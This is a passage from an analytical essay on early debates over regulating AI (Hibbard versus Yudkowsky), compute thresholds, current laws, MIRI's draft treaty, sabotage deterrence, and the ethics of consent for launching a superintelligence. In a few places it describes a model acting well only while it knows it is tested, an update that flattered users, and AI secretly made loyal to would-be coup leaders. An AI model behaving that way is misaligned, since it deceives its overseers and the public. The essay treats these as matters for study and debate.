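So far, events have supported Hibbard's view of how quickly ideas spread and Yudkowsky's view of inspection. Engineers know a great deal about what makes a reactor unsafe, but nobody can reliably determine a neural network's goals by examining it. An official today would have to rely heavily on testing how the model behaves, and a model that recognised the test might behave well only until it ended.

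In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had already argued that no law could ensure Friendliness. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a nanomachine encrypts its blueprint so that a copying error scrambles it. But he compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring modular code, meaning code divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who don't understand modularity will write code that looks modular but probably isn't.

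He also argued that a review board could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board might impose bad ideas on all the others. But at least one of the hundred leading projects he feared would very probably be less competent than the board.

### Hibbard's draft rule

On 26 May Hibbard described three choices: governments could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; leave it alone, as the Institute and most SL4 members wanted; or allow it and regulate it. He thought a ban was technically impossible, because outlaws would build AI anyway as the technology matured. He also thought that the public would reject unregulated AI, just as it would reject unregulated nuclear power, and that without regulation an unsafe Singularity was almost certain. He therefore favored regulation, but didn't want it to begin until a project achieved a breakthrough.

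He answered the objection that officials were too stupid to understand an AI by pointing out that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that designers would have to convince the inspectors. He doubted that rules would handicap honest projects, since an outlaw would have to hide computers, staff and network connections, while the government could give lawful projects enormous resources. If AIs later designed successors too complicated for people to check, he would let safe AIs check one another's designs, which works only if the first ones are safe.

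Hibbard admitted that regulation might slightly raise the risk of an attack with grey goo, but he put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". He gave little argument for that number, though his case depends heavily on it. He called countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem" and hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing. That hope looks weak now that China is the United States' main rival in AI.

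The same day, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no supporter of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard replied on 29 May that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to refine his answer.

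His rule covered any machine that could learn and could perform at least N mathematical operations a second. He defined learning as a change in the machine's responses over time. Such a machine had to start with human happiness as its only "reinforcement value", meaning the thing it learns to produce more of. He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, low enough that machines below the limit would not be much more intelligent than humans. Harmless learning programs that needed more computing power could get exemptions but would be inspected, and courts would settle disputes.

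Hibbard offered two ways to enforce a limit on learning machines. In the strict version, only a government project could build machines above the limit. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs and enough money to attract people who might otherwise join outlaws. In the milder version, private projects could also get licences if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams and convinced them that the design complied.

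Hibbard would catch everyone else by watching chips and experts. Chips are everywhere, but few factories can make them, so governments could require manufacturers to build in a control. Any chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one problem, and would stop unless it had an inspection certificate. Hibbard borrowed this idea from a plan he opposed, which would have put copyright protection into every chip. Governments could also ban open sales of the faster chips and keep them in inspected centres.

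Police could recruit informers among the experts, since an ambitious project needs many people and some of them will quarrel or take bribes. International treaties would ban military learning machines above the limit. Bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate the rules and inspections.

Hibbard also listed surprises that could upset the plan. Somebody might invent vastly cheaper computing, or Goertzel's project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations a second. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers. A PlayStation 2 ran at about 6 × 10⁹ operations a second, so a million together would have run at six times the limit, although each console was too slow to need the built-in control.

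### Why "human happiness" was a dangerous requirement

Hibbard wanted experts in human behaviour to train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. The AI would then try to produce what the program recognised. Yudkowsky objected that a drug would satisfy this goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with whatever scored best.

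Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn what really makes people happy over the long term, such as freedom, friends and a loving family. He compared it to a baby, whose simple pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. When Yudkowsky later described a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces, Hibbard called the scenario contradictory in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), arguing that an AI able to control a galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

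The AI could surely tell the difference, but that would protect people only if its goal depended on that difference. If the recognition program gives both a high score, an AI that knows which is human still has no reason to prefer the human. Developers have since met a mild version of this problem. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Its training had partly rewarded the model for users' approval.

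In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a related mistake. An AI with this kind of goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but said his admission had made it moot.

His draft rule would therefore have forced every licensed project to build in the same dangerous goal. Without the rule, some teams might have chosen a better one. The limit on computing power avoids this problem, because a government can restrict large machines without knowing what goal would make them safe.

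Yudkowsky thought the mistake showed what was wrong with giving the decision to politicians. He wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins had argued a week earlier that most Americans believed in demons and barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard said people would have to decide for themselves whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute.

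But one researcher, not Congress or the voters, wrote and published the rule, and a critic found the flaw the same day. A private team that kept a similar goal secret would have had no such critic, so the episode is at least as good an argument for requiring developers to show their designs to outsiders.

Three years later, before a conference on the Singularity at Stanford, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design "other than through government action"? Hibbard had found a real gap, because a Friendly design protects people only if the first team to succeed uses it, and Yudkowsky had ruled out making anyone do so.

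### One chip now reaches the 2003 limit

In 2003 the limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second looked generous. It was 25 times the speed of the giant computing facility Hibbard gave as an example of where machine intelligence would probably appear first.

A single chip now runs at about Hibbard's limit. NVIDIA (2024) lists its H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 2,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. A footnote gives half that speed for ordinary work, because the higher figure applies only when the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Half of NVIDIA's more exact figure, 1,979 trillion, is about 989 trillion, or 0.99 × 10¹⁵. With less precise 8-bit numbers, which developers also use for training, the chip runs twice as fast, well above the limit. In 2025 it cost roughly $30,000.

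His lower threshold, for chips that needed the built-in control, is even more outdated. He set it at 10¹² operations a second at most, about where he had read that chips would stop improving. A PlayStation 5 runs at about 10¹³, so his strictest measures would have prevented shops from selling it.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ total operations for training a model, whereas Hibbard limited a machine's speed to 10¹⁵ operations a second. One chip running at Hibbard's limit would take about 317 years to reach the EU threshold. A company with 100,000 such chips could reach it in a little over a day.

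Inspectors can use a limit on computing speed to identify which machines to watch before anyone uses them. A limit on total computation tracks a model's ability more closely, but to enforce it, inspectors have to know what the machines were doing and for how long.

Both kinds of limit become outdated as chips and algorithms improve. Faster chips push more ordinary machines over a fixed speed limit. Better algorithms let developers produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on training allows increasingly capable models. A government that raises its limit to spare game consoles may therefore allow the development it meant to prevent.

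### The laws in force

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Like Hibbard's, this threshold was based on computing speed, but it was 100,000 times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main thresholds now in force are based on the total number of operations used to train a model.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as a possible "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer may still build and sell it, but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,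 whichever is higher. It can also change the threshold or apply the same rules to models below it.

California requires developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents within 15 days. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

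These laws are much weaker than even Hibbard's milder version, which would have made designers convince an inspector before going ahead. None of these laws requires a licence to train a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a federal law that would let the government block risky training.

The EU's law also exempts much research and testing before a product goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it covers tests like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Reports and fines can correct a careless company over several years, but they would do little against a hard takeoff, which could be over before the first report was due.

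### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, now wants far stricter rules than the one it rejected in 2003. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could make it safe. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join or face pressure such as sanctions.

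The draft combines limits on total training with a limit on speed. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and run at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, only 16 times Hibbard's limit. The table shows how long training would take if each chip ran at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, half its top 8-bit speed.

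| Operations in training | Rule | One H100 | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: approval needed above this | 4 months | 7 days | 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models above this | 3 years | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on all training above this | 32 years | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumed systemic risk above this | 317 years | 20 years | 28 hours |
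| 10²⁶ | California: duties apply above this | 3,200 years | 200 years | 12 days |

The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about three times that many. Someone secretly training a model on 16 chips, which can legally go undeclared and unmonitored, would need two years to reach the limit, and Scher and colleagues consider that impractical. But according to the table, the same chips could pass the limit on retraining an existing model in ten weeks, and anyone can already download many powerful models.

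A cheat could also divide the work among clusters. Twenty such clusters, costing about $10 million in total, could reach 10²⁴ in five weeks if they trained together efficiently. The draft forbids this and restricts research into training across scattered sites, but inspectors would still have to find the clusters. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

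Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them to declared sites. They would then update a register of chips every 90 days, and broken chips would stay on it until inspectors certified their destruction. Since a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. The draft allows for chips that the authorities can switch off remotely, much as Hibbard wanted. But Scher and colleagues think a secure way to control chips remotely is probably two to five years away, so inspectors would have to visit in person.

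The treaty would restrict research too, because limits on chips alone would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved roughly two years' worth of computation.

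The draft would therefore forbid people to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. This is a severe restriction, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers involved. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument that limits on computing power must be backed by limits on research is convincing, but research is harder to monitor than chips, and a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed.

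To catch such cheating, governments would interview researchers, watch where they worked, and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, which makes watching them more realistic than watching every programmer. Hibbard's police informers would have had a similar job.

A more basic weakness of the inspection rules is that the United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of itself. Inspecting a suspected site this way needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's executive council, and at first those two countries would be the only members. The treaty would therefore be least able to check the two countries that matter most, although refusing an inspection would look suspicious and each country would still have its own spies and satellites.

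The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people used them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point was much closer by late 2026. A company could now use its existing models to search for better algorithms without training new ones, so a treaty would need more intrusive monitoring than the draft describes.

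The draft and Hibbard's rule share much, including limits on computing power, control of chips, inspectors and an international body. There was also a personal connection, as Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* that he became a research associate at MIRI in December 2012. But Scher and colleagues do not cite him, and there is no other evidence that he influenced them. They repeatedly cite nuclear treaties and the IAEA, which Hibbard also used as a model, so this common source is enough to explain the resemblance.

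### Deterrence by sabotage

If sanctions failed, members of MIRI's proposed treaty could act to disrupt a forbidden project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the threat of sabotage a central restraint, even between governments that have signed no agreement. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

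"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one country came close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might keep control of the machine and dominate them, or lose control and endanger everybody. The rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project first. They could spy on it, secretly sabotage its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A government that expected this would see little point in racing.

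Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would notice it and respond. The same objection applies to the strict version of Hibbard's rule, in which a single government builds what it forbids everyone else to build.

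Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the nuclear comparison. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to strike back after an attack. To stop an AI project, it would have to strike first, before the project had harmed anyone, and might start a war with a nuclear power.

The threat also has to be reliable. Suppose rivals have a 70 per cent chance of discovering a project in time, and a 70 per cent chance of crippling it if they do. The project still has a 51 per cent chance of surviving, which might tempt a government that hoped to dominate the world. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since developers keep copies of their work.

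The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubted that governments could see enough of one another's progress. They might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or attack a harmless project by mistake. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, argued that deterrence would need a clearer line, one that rivals could see a country cross well before its AI began to improve itself rapidly. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that spies could learn a good deal, and that deterrence doesn't require perfect information or an exact line.

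Threatening to attack an AI project may deter a large one that grows over several years. But if the decisive rise in capability takes only days, spies have to recognise it before it starts. If it takes years, governments may not think any particular month's progress is worth a war. Monitoring under a treaty would give governments better information than spying alone, so a treaty and the threat of attack could support each other.

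*Superintelligence Strategy* resembles Leitl's proposal to destroy laboratories and Yudkowsky's 2023 article asking governments to be willing to bomb data centres. Its stated model is nuclear strategy, and no documented influence connects it to Leitl. Governments can gather more intelligence and apply pressure in more ways than a lone bomber. But each would still judge for itself when a rival's project had become too dangerous, and two governments could easily reach that conclusion about each other.

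## By what right could one team act for everyone?

Suppose a team launches a self-improving AI without asking anyone, and nobody dies, most diseases disappear, and the AI treats everyone fairly. The team has still wronged the people it helped if launching the AI is like operating on a competent adult without permission. A surgeon who does that commits a legal wrong even if the operation succeeds, because the patient had a right to refuse.

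The Singularity Institute answered that its programmers would have no more say over the future than anyone else. Yudkowsky worked this out between 2001 and 2004, and he took the problem more seriously than most people building AI at the time. But he was mainly trying to make the AI fair to people, which is different from getting their permission to start it.

### Programmer independence

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky divided a human mind into the machinery that nearly everyone shares, the traits that vary in strength from person to person, and each individual's beliefs and ideas. A Friendly AI would ultimately base its values on the shared machinery and the normal range of traits, and use nothing from its programmers' personal beliefs. He called this programmer independence.

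He expected selfish wishes to cancel out when the AI combined everybody's wishes, because each person wants to favour someone different, while wishes for everyone to do well would add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each person's wish to come first is a thousand times as strong as their wish for general fairness. Among six billion people, any one person's wish to come first has a thousand units of support, while fairness has six billion. Selfish wishes cancel out less well when a group shares them. If a billion people want the same nation or religion to come first, and want it just as strongly, that wish has a trillion units of support, and only opposition from everyone else can outweigh it.

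Yudkowsky illustrated fairness with two children and a candy bar. The boy wants all of it and the girl wants to split it equally. Giving the boy three-quarters as a compromise would be unfair, because his greed should not move the starting point away from an equal split. This is convincing for a candy bar, but adults also disagree about whether an equal split is the right starting point. Some think people who worked for a thing should get more of it, and others would give more to those who need it most.

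By June 2002, when Leitl challenged him, Yudkowsky was describing the programmers as sample humans, from whom the AI would learn how people form and revise moral views. Leitl said his only instructions to an AI about to take off would be an emergency shutdown or high explosive, and a report to the Turing Police. Yudkowsky asked how he would justify those instructions to an AI, or to another human. The AI was supposed to weigh Leitl's objections for itself, but it would do so only after the launch, and someone other than Leitl would have built it.

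### Could an army build a Friendly AI?

If the builder's identity makes no difference, an army should be able to build a Friendly AI as well as a charity can. SL4 members discussed this case in June 2002. One of them, Stephen Reed, worked at Cycorp, which was building a huge collection of common-sense knowledge, partly with money from the Pentagon's research agency.

In *Military Friendly AI* (2002), Yudkowsky wrote that he would have liked to call military development too dangerous, but his theory did not support this. He argued that people of conscience become soldiers, so a researcher who honestly thought the work was right could build a Friendly AI that controlled weapons. If the war turned out to be unjust, he wrote, the AI should mature, say "Oops" and get over it.

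He was more worried about the researcher's superiors. If a young AI refused to fight a war, he thought its makers should celebrate. He said that if the Institute sold an advertising AI that refused to target cigarette ads, it would refund the customer and then celebrate too. But commanders who wanted a weapon would probably override the AI or talk it out of its objections, which would damage its ability to correct moral mistakes. He saw the same danger in any company whose owners cared more about something else than about the Singularity.

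So it matters who builds the AI, because builders differ in whom they answer to. This is awkward for the Institute's claim to act on everyone's behalf. People normally control armies and companies by making them answer to somebody outside, but a team that answered to nobody would find it easiest to meet Yudkowsky's conditions. He also considered only whether the war would damage the AI, not the harm to the people it attacked.

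By 2003 Yudkowsky thought that excluding the programmers' opinions was not enough. He told Hibbard that one civilisation imposing its values on the next billion years would be no fairer than one person doing so. The AI would have to represent the whole species and be able to improve morally, as people can. This was why he said there was nothing to fight over. But people could still fight over when to start even a perfectly fair AI. A ninety-year-old might accept a large risk to have it launched this year, while a twenty-year-old would do better to wait for more testing.

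### What humanity would want if it knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that a powerful AI should act on people's volitions and not simply do as they ask. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in another sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's volition.

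The AI would model people's minds in as much detail as needed. It would predict what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people they wished to be. It would also predict how they would influence one another as they matured together. It would then look for wishes that these imagined future people shared.

Three quantities would limit what the AI did with its prediction. Spread is the uncertainty in the prediction, muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the prediction as a whole was too chaotic, the AI would ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of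 guessing.

Yudkowsky meant this as a first step, not a permanent government. Humanity's extrapolated volition could replace the procedure with a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that some of the rules about agreement might make the first version too hard to replace, and he left both opinions in the text.

Two of Yudkowsky's stated aims concern the right to decide. He wanted to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny, since the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to give people no motive to fight over the first design. To illustrate the second aim, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence, were cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and asked what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. Telling him to obey the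 Qur'an would be useless. But they could tell him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation, and then they would have a reason to do the same. Yudkowsky tried to follow the advice he would have given them.

The thought experiment gives rivals a good reason to settle on the same design, but it works only for builders who already doubt themselves. Yudkowsky explicitly excluded anyone who just wanted to take over the world.

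### The Last Judge and the off switch

Yudkowsky conceded that the procedure might produce something terrible. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He still refused to include a bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong and that imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world.

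Christian Rovner, who described himself as a libertarian, was uncomfortable that the majority could coerce people who wanted only to be left alone. Yudkowsky replied that a collective system could later grant everyone independence, whereas a system that began with separate individuals could never change its own basic rules. He had once been that sort of libertarian but was no longer sure.

His main protection was to let the programmers shut the AI down at any point before the final decision, but not adjust the result to suit themselves. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The design might also need a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

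If the first attempt failed, Yudkowsky would allow the team about three tries. Picking one result out of n gives the programmers log₂ n bits of influence over the future, so three tries give them about 1.6 bits. Sixteen tries, which he thought far too many, would give them 4 bits. These figures don't include the programmers' influence through choosing which designs to try.

### Objections to the plan

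In 2002 Leitl argued that making an entity to decide humanity's future is itself a decision about that future. Two years later Yudkowsky agreed: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different permanent results, but said that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the course of history. The comparison does little to justify a team acting for everyone, because the team, unlike the bird, could ask for permission.

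Yudkowsky also joked that he would roll thirteen dice to choose the program's random seed. Rolling dice is a fair way to make an arbitrary choice like that, but not to decide whose minds to include. He would have started with living humans and let them decide whether to admit chimpanzees. That may well be the right choice, but the programmers would have made it, and it has winners and losers.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that the Institute would get to carry out its promises. He thought richer competitors such as Google, Microsoft and the Pentagon would probably build AI first. If the Institute did succeed, he thought the American government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee. When Davida tried to patent an encryption device in the late 1970s,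 the government suppressed his work.

The precedent is mixed. The government soon withdrew its order against Davida after protests, and Hibbard noted that the government later more or less gave up suppressing such research. But a working superintelligence would matter much more to a government than one encryption device. If the state took over, the programmers' impartiality would not protect anyone, and their new superiors would be the sort of people Yudkowsky had warned about in 2002.

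Hibbard also expected that people's extrapolated wishes would often fail to agree. The AI would then not act, and he asked how that would stop others from building a superintelligence by some other method. Yudkowsky had given two partial answers in 2004. He thought wishes were more likely to agree than they appeared, because hatreds between hostile groups cancel out while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. If there was still no agreement, the team could extrapolate from an idealised generic human, or from an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. Either might produce an AI that could act, but it would act on the wishes of whomever its makers had chosen rather than those of humanity.

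In a note to his 2003 critique, Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public. It reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued more fundamentally that societies had gradually moved towards equality, and that intelligent machines could reverse this by ending the rough equality of intelligence among people.

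The charge of contempt is only partly fair. Yudkowsky wanted to include every living person, which no democracy has ever done, and he expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched what they would want on reflection. He was also right that democracy doesn't make people infallible. But people can defend democracy without thinking that voters are always right, because it lets the public remove rulers who turn out to be wrong.

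Yudkowsky also discouraged the discussion that a public decision would need. He charged SL4 members $10 to argue for 48 hours about what kind of world his procedure would produce, or $1,000 to argue about it until the Singularity. They could point out problems for free. He feared that speculation would distract people from the technical work, which was reasonable on a mailing list. But most people would want to know what kind of world a launch would produce before agreeing to it.

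Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should accept an "alien 'gift'" when it could improve itself. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would give people time to grow up, and that on this one occasion she could assign the moral responsibility to the Institute and its donors. Taking responsibility is honourable, but it doesn't mean the people affected have given permission.

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, argued that even a safe, working version of the plan would be wrong because an outside agent would decide humanity's fate. Yudkowsky had already rejected this description in June 2004, arguing that the collective volition would itself decide what code the AI ran, rather than being something external that an independent AI would try to satisfy. His reply depends on whether people would recognise the predicted volition as their own will, and by definition they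 might find a very distant prediction incomprehensible.

Cortese wanted the AI to raise human intelligence to its own level before each new round of self-improvement. This would keep power more equal, but somebody would still have to start that AI, which would then alter everyone's brain. People would have at least as much right to refuse that.

### Public support as a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Under this rule, a team with a perfectly safe design would still have to wait for public support. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence* objects that companies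 are going ahead without broad public consent.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. That is about one person in 160,000 worldwide, and the signatories chose themselves, so a poll is better evidence of what the public thinks. A commenter on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* quoted results from a nonprofit's survey of Americans. About 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported the current fast, unregulated development.

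Given these answers, the companies cannot claim public support in America, but the answers leave open whom people would trust to decide and whether they would accept a launch that experts had declared safe. The statement also doesn't specify how to measure public support, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of Indians and Nigerians.

Another reason to ask who decides is that AI could help a few people seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, points out that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do those jobs, a few people could make the systems loyal to themselves, perhaps secretly, or keep the most powerful abilities to themselves. The paper recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties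 and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

Yudkowsky's 2003 view that power-seekers would understand too little to succeed now looks too optimistic. Developers can train models to follow instructions fairly well without any deep understanding, so a would-be dictator may not need it either. Such a person could also promise an impartial AI in the same words Yudkowsky used. Outsiders would have no reason to believe either promise unless they could inspect the system.

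### Voting, representatives and hypothetical consent

A worldwide vote would come closest to asking everyone. But if two-thirds of humanity voted for a launch, about 2.7 billion people would face a risk they had rejected or, like small children, could not judge. Requiring unanimity would let one person stop everybody else, including people who will die without treatments that AI might discover. Those people have not consented to waiting either. But unlike a launch that kills everyone, a ban can be lifted by a later vote, though too late for some.

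Yudkowsky doubted that people alive today should have a veto over the future. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, many of whom would have been horrified by racial equality and even more by interracial marriage. He was right that people can reject moral progress. But nearly all voters in 1800 were white men, and enslaved people would surely have voted differently on slavery. His example is therefore a stronger argument against a narrow electorate than against asking everyone.

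Elected representatives can study a proposal more carefully than most voters can, and governments routinely accept risks on their citizens' behalf. But the American government represents only about 4 per cent of humanity. The United States and China, which would be the first members of the executive council in MIRI's draft treaty, together have about a fifth of the world's people, and China's leaders do not face competitive elections. A treaty that most countries had ratified after a long public debate would provide a much stronger claim to act for everyone than a licence from one government, though many people would still have had no real say.

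Yudkowsky's procedure relies on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under better conditions. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If someone would have agreed to something, that may show it is good for them, but it doesn't mean they did agree. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient by assuming consent, but not a conscious patient who refuses. Yudkowsky described his plan as "emergency first aid" for civilisation, but most people are able to give or refuse consent, and nobody has asked them.

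Yudkowsky's own essay contains the best argument for asking people's permission. He wrote that a person should not act on a friend's supposed volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the person should defer to him, because humans extrapolate badly and like to meddle. Yudkowsky exempted a superintelligence from this rule, but humans would decide whether to start one. By his standard, they would need Fred's actual agreement to the launch, even if the AI could later work out what else Fred wanted.

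The off switch could combine the two kinds of consent. Yudkowsky thought that saying no before the final decision would leave humanity no worse off. A body answerable to many countries could therefore hold the switch, instead of the programmers or a judge they appointed. That body might reject a good future because some of it seemed shocking, but people could then examine the reasons and try again.

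They could try again only if no rival was about to launch something worse. If one was, the team might plead necessity, like someone who breaks down a stranger's door to put out a fire. Necessity might excuse a pivotal act, a single action taken with advanced AI to prevent anyone from launching a dangerous one, but it would not excuse going on to rewrite the rules everyone lives by. The team would also have to be right about the danger, which is hard to ensure when the people judging it are also the ones who want to act.

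## Why might a well-meaning team act too soon?

A team that says it has to launch may be sincere, clever and careful, and still launch when it should not. If several teams could each take a risky step alone, the one that takes it will usually be the one most optimistic about it, and the most optimistic judgment in a group is usually too optimistic.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Bostrom and Sandberg had both taken part in the Extropians list, and the paper cites two works by Hanson on why people disagree, so its link with those circles is documented. Nothing shows that the quarrel between Leitl and Yudkowsky prompted the paper.

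One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a closer parallel to the AI builders. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. Yudkowsky made the same kind of argument for hurrying in 2000, citing the danger of a nanotechnology war.

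### Five actors and one bad idea

In the model, N actors all want a step to happen if and only if it would be good for everyone. The step's true value is V, which is negative if the step does harm. Nobody knows V, so each actor estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, a given actor wrongly approves a harmful step with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N independent actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

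Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, at least one goes ahead 58 per cent of the time.

| True value of the step | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% |
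| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 90% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| +1 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

None of these actors is selfish, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. But whether the group acts depends only on the highest judgement. When five people judge a step whose true value is −1, the highest of their judgements averages about +0.16, so the most hopeful of them typically thinks the step is slightly good. Such a group almost never misses a good step, but it also takes many bad ones.

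The same arithmetic applies to people who would use force to prevent a launch, as Leitl proposed. Suppose ten people could each bomb a laboratory, and the true value of attacking it is −1, so they ought to leave it alone. There is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of them will attack, and the most frightened person is the most likely to do so.

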